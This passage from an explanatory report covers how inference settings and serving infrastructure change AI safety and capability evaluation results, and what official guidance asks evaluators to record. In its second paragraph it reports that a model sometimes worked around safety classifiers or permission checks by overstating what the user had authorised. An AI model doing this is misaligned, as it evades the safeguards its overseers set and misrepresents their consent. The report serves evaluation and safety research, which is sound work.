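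The software around a model can make a dangerous capability look smaller than it is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise where expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology problems. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model. No team's report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If the software caused some of the operational problems, the same weights might do better in a more reliable setup, so Anthropic cannot treat these scores as the model's limit.

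Evidence from real use avoids some of these problems because it starts with the settings people have. When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1, the company found that the model occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. These and other failures occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour, made by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. However, an AI company's employees may use a model quite differently from its customers, so these rates may not apply to customers' use.

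The number of configurations under one name keeps growing. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two again share an underlying model, and both have an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly at twice the input price. If customers can combine these options freely, two levels of safeguards, two speeds and five effort levels make 20 configurations, before anyone changes the system prompt or the length of the conversation.

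### What official guidance asks for

Governments have started to set out what evaluators should record. The most detailed advice on inference settings is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July 2026. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, and its guidance is for outside organisations that run existing automated tests. It asks them to:

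- document and justify the temperature and other sampling settings;
- report the reasoning effort and choose it to fit the purpose of the test;
- name the provider and record any known details of how it serves the model;
- state whether the model's safeguards were on or off, and why;
- keep full logs, together with the model version, the version of the test code and the prompt templates.

An evaluator who did all this would report far more than the two fields in the Evaluation Cards audit. The guidance also warns that batching can make answers vary at temperature zero, and that quantization, engine bugs or a wrong chat template can degrade a model without any obvious sign in the average score.

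According to the network, whether to hold the settings constant depends on the evaluation's aim. Evaluators should always score different models' answers the same way. But if they want to know what each model can do at its best, they may generate the answers with different prompts and settings, since a prompt that suits one model may hold back another.

Choosing the best-scoring settings for each model inflates its score. If an evaluator tries five equally good settings and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 3.5 points too high on average, because the evaluator picked the luckiest run. The network proposes choosing the settings on one part of the test and reporting the score on another. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the other 20% to 30% for the final score, though it adds that the absolute number of questions matters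 more than the percentage. Keeping a quarter of GPQA Diamond for the final score would leave about 50 questions and increase the standard error to 6 points, so splitting a test of this size may add more error than it removes.

The advice on detecting a badly served model is weaker. The suggested check is whether early results from a small "exploratory" set are broadly consistent with the developer's published score, but the suggested set has two to five questions. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right when properly served and 60% on a faulty endpoint. With five questions, the faulty endpoint has a 34% chance of matching or beating the good endpoint's average of four correct answers, and the good endpoint has a 26% chance of getting three or fewer. Evaluators need a much larger sample to notice even a 20-point loss. They also need to know which settings the developer used, which the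 Evaluation Cards audit found developers hardly ever reported.

For safety and alignment, the main limitation of the network's guidance is its scope. It largely covers capability tests and excludes tests of safeguards, such as refusal tests, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes tests of agents, although it says that many of its practices apply to them. A difference between the evaluator's settings and the customer's is most likely to matter in these excluded tests, because they measure how a model usually behaves.

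The network builds on NIST AI 800-2, guidance that the US standards agency released as a draft in January 2026. The draft's principles include comparability, cost control and external validity, meaning that test results should hold in the real world. For external validity, a test of a customer-service model should use prompts, conversations and tasks like those in real customer service. The same principle would favour using the product's normal effort level and system prompt, unless the evaluator is looking for the limit of the model's ability.

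The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses similar terms. According to the network, an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer can hardly demonstrate reproducibility without recording the inference configuration. External validity requires some argument that a result from that configuration also holds for the product.

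### Testing without trying every combination

Matching every user's settings would require a very large number of tests. Five settings with four values each make 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 configurations. Larsen's refusal study collected 20 answers to each of 876 requests, or 17,520 answers per model. Repeating that in every configuration would take almost 18 million answers for one model, and the next update would make many of the results out of date. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have limited resources, but it leaves open which practices they should prioritize and whether less resource-intensive versions of a test are good enough.

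Evaluators can find most large effects without testing all 1,024 configurations by starting with the default that most customers use and changing one setting at a time. With four values per setting, they would test the default plus 15 variations. If they collect 20 answers per request for the default and one for each variation, the total is 30,660 answers, or 1.75 times as many as for the default alone. At a refusal rate of 90%, a single pass through 876 requests has a standard error of about one point. This is precise enough to detect a large loss of refusals, such as Qwen 2.5 7B's drop to 69% with one of vLLM's 8-bit cache formats. A single pass is much less useful for detecting rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 42% chance that the pass contains no harmful answers.

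Changing one setting at a time can also miss effects that depend on two settings together. For example, high reasoning effort made gpt-oss-120b much safer than medium effort only when the pieces of a harmful request were scattered through a long text. An evaluator who varied effort only on short prompts would have concluded that it hardly affected safety.

A better choice of configurations can cover such pairs with the same number of tests. With five settings and four values each, an evaluator can pick 16 configurations in which every value of each setting appears together with every value of every other setting. Each effort level, for example, is tested once at each context length and once at each temperature. However, several settings change between any two of these configurations, so the evaluator has to run further tests to find the cause of a bad result. The 16 configurations also include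 only a quarter of the possible combinations of three values, so they could miss a fault that occurs only with a particular batch size, model and chip.

The test plan should include likely extremes, even if few customers use them. For a coding agent, these might be the lowest and highest effort levels, the longest supported context and the most compressed cache the operator is willing to run. Evaluators can leave out combinations that the product doesn't allow. They should give more weight to settings that could plausibly cause serious harm, such as whether an agent compacts the user's instructions, than to small differences in top-p.

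After that, the operator's main task is to test changes before they reach customers. A new default effort level, cache format or engine version affects everyone who hasn't chosen a setting, so the operator can run the same requests on the old and new configurations and compare the outputs. For batching changes, Kadadekar's results suggest screening the outputs for changed text before scoring refusals. After release, the operator can keep testing the live service, as Anthropic promised to do after its infrastructure bugs.

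Outside evaluators can fix and report only some of these settings. They can choose the effort level, the prompt, and usually the input length. On a commercial endpoint, though, they can't see or control the batch size or the KV cache format, and they don't know in advance when the operator will change them. They can record the date and the provider, rerun a small part of the test at intervals, and ask the operator what it has changed since the last run.
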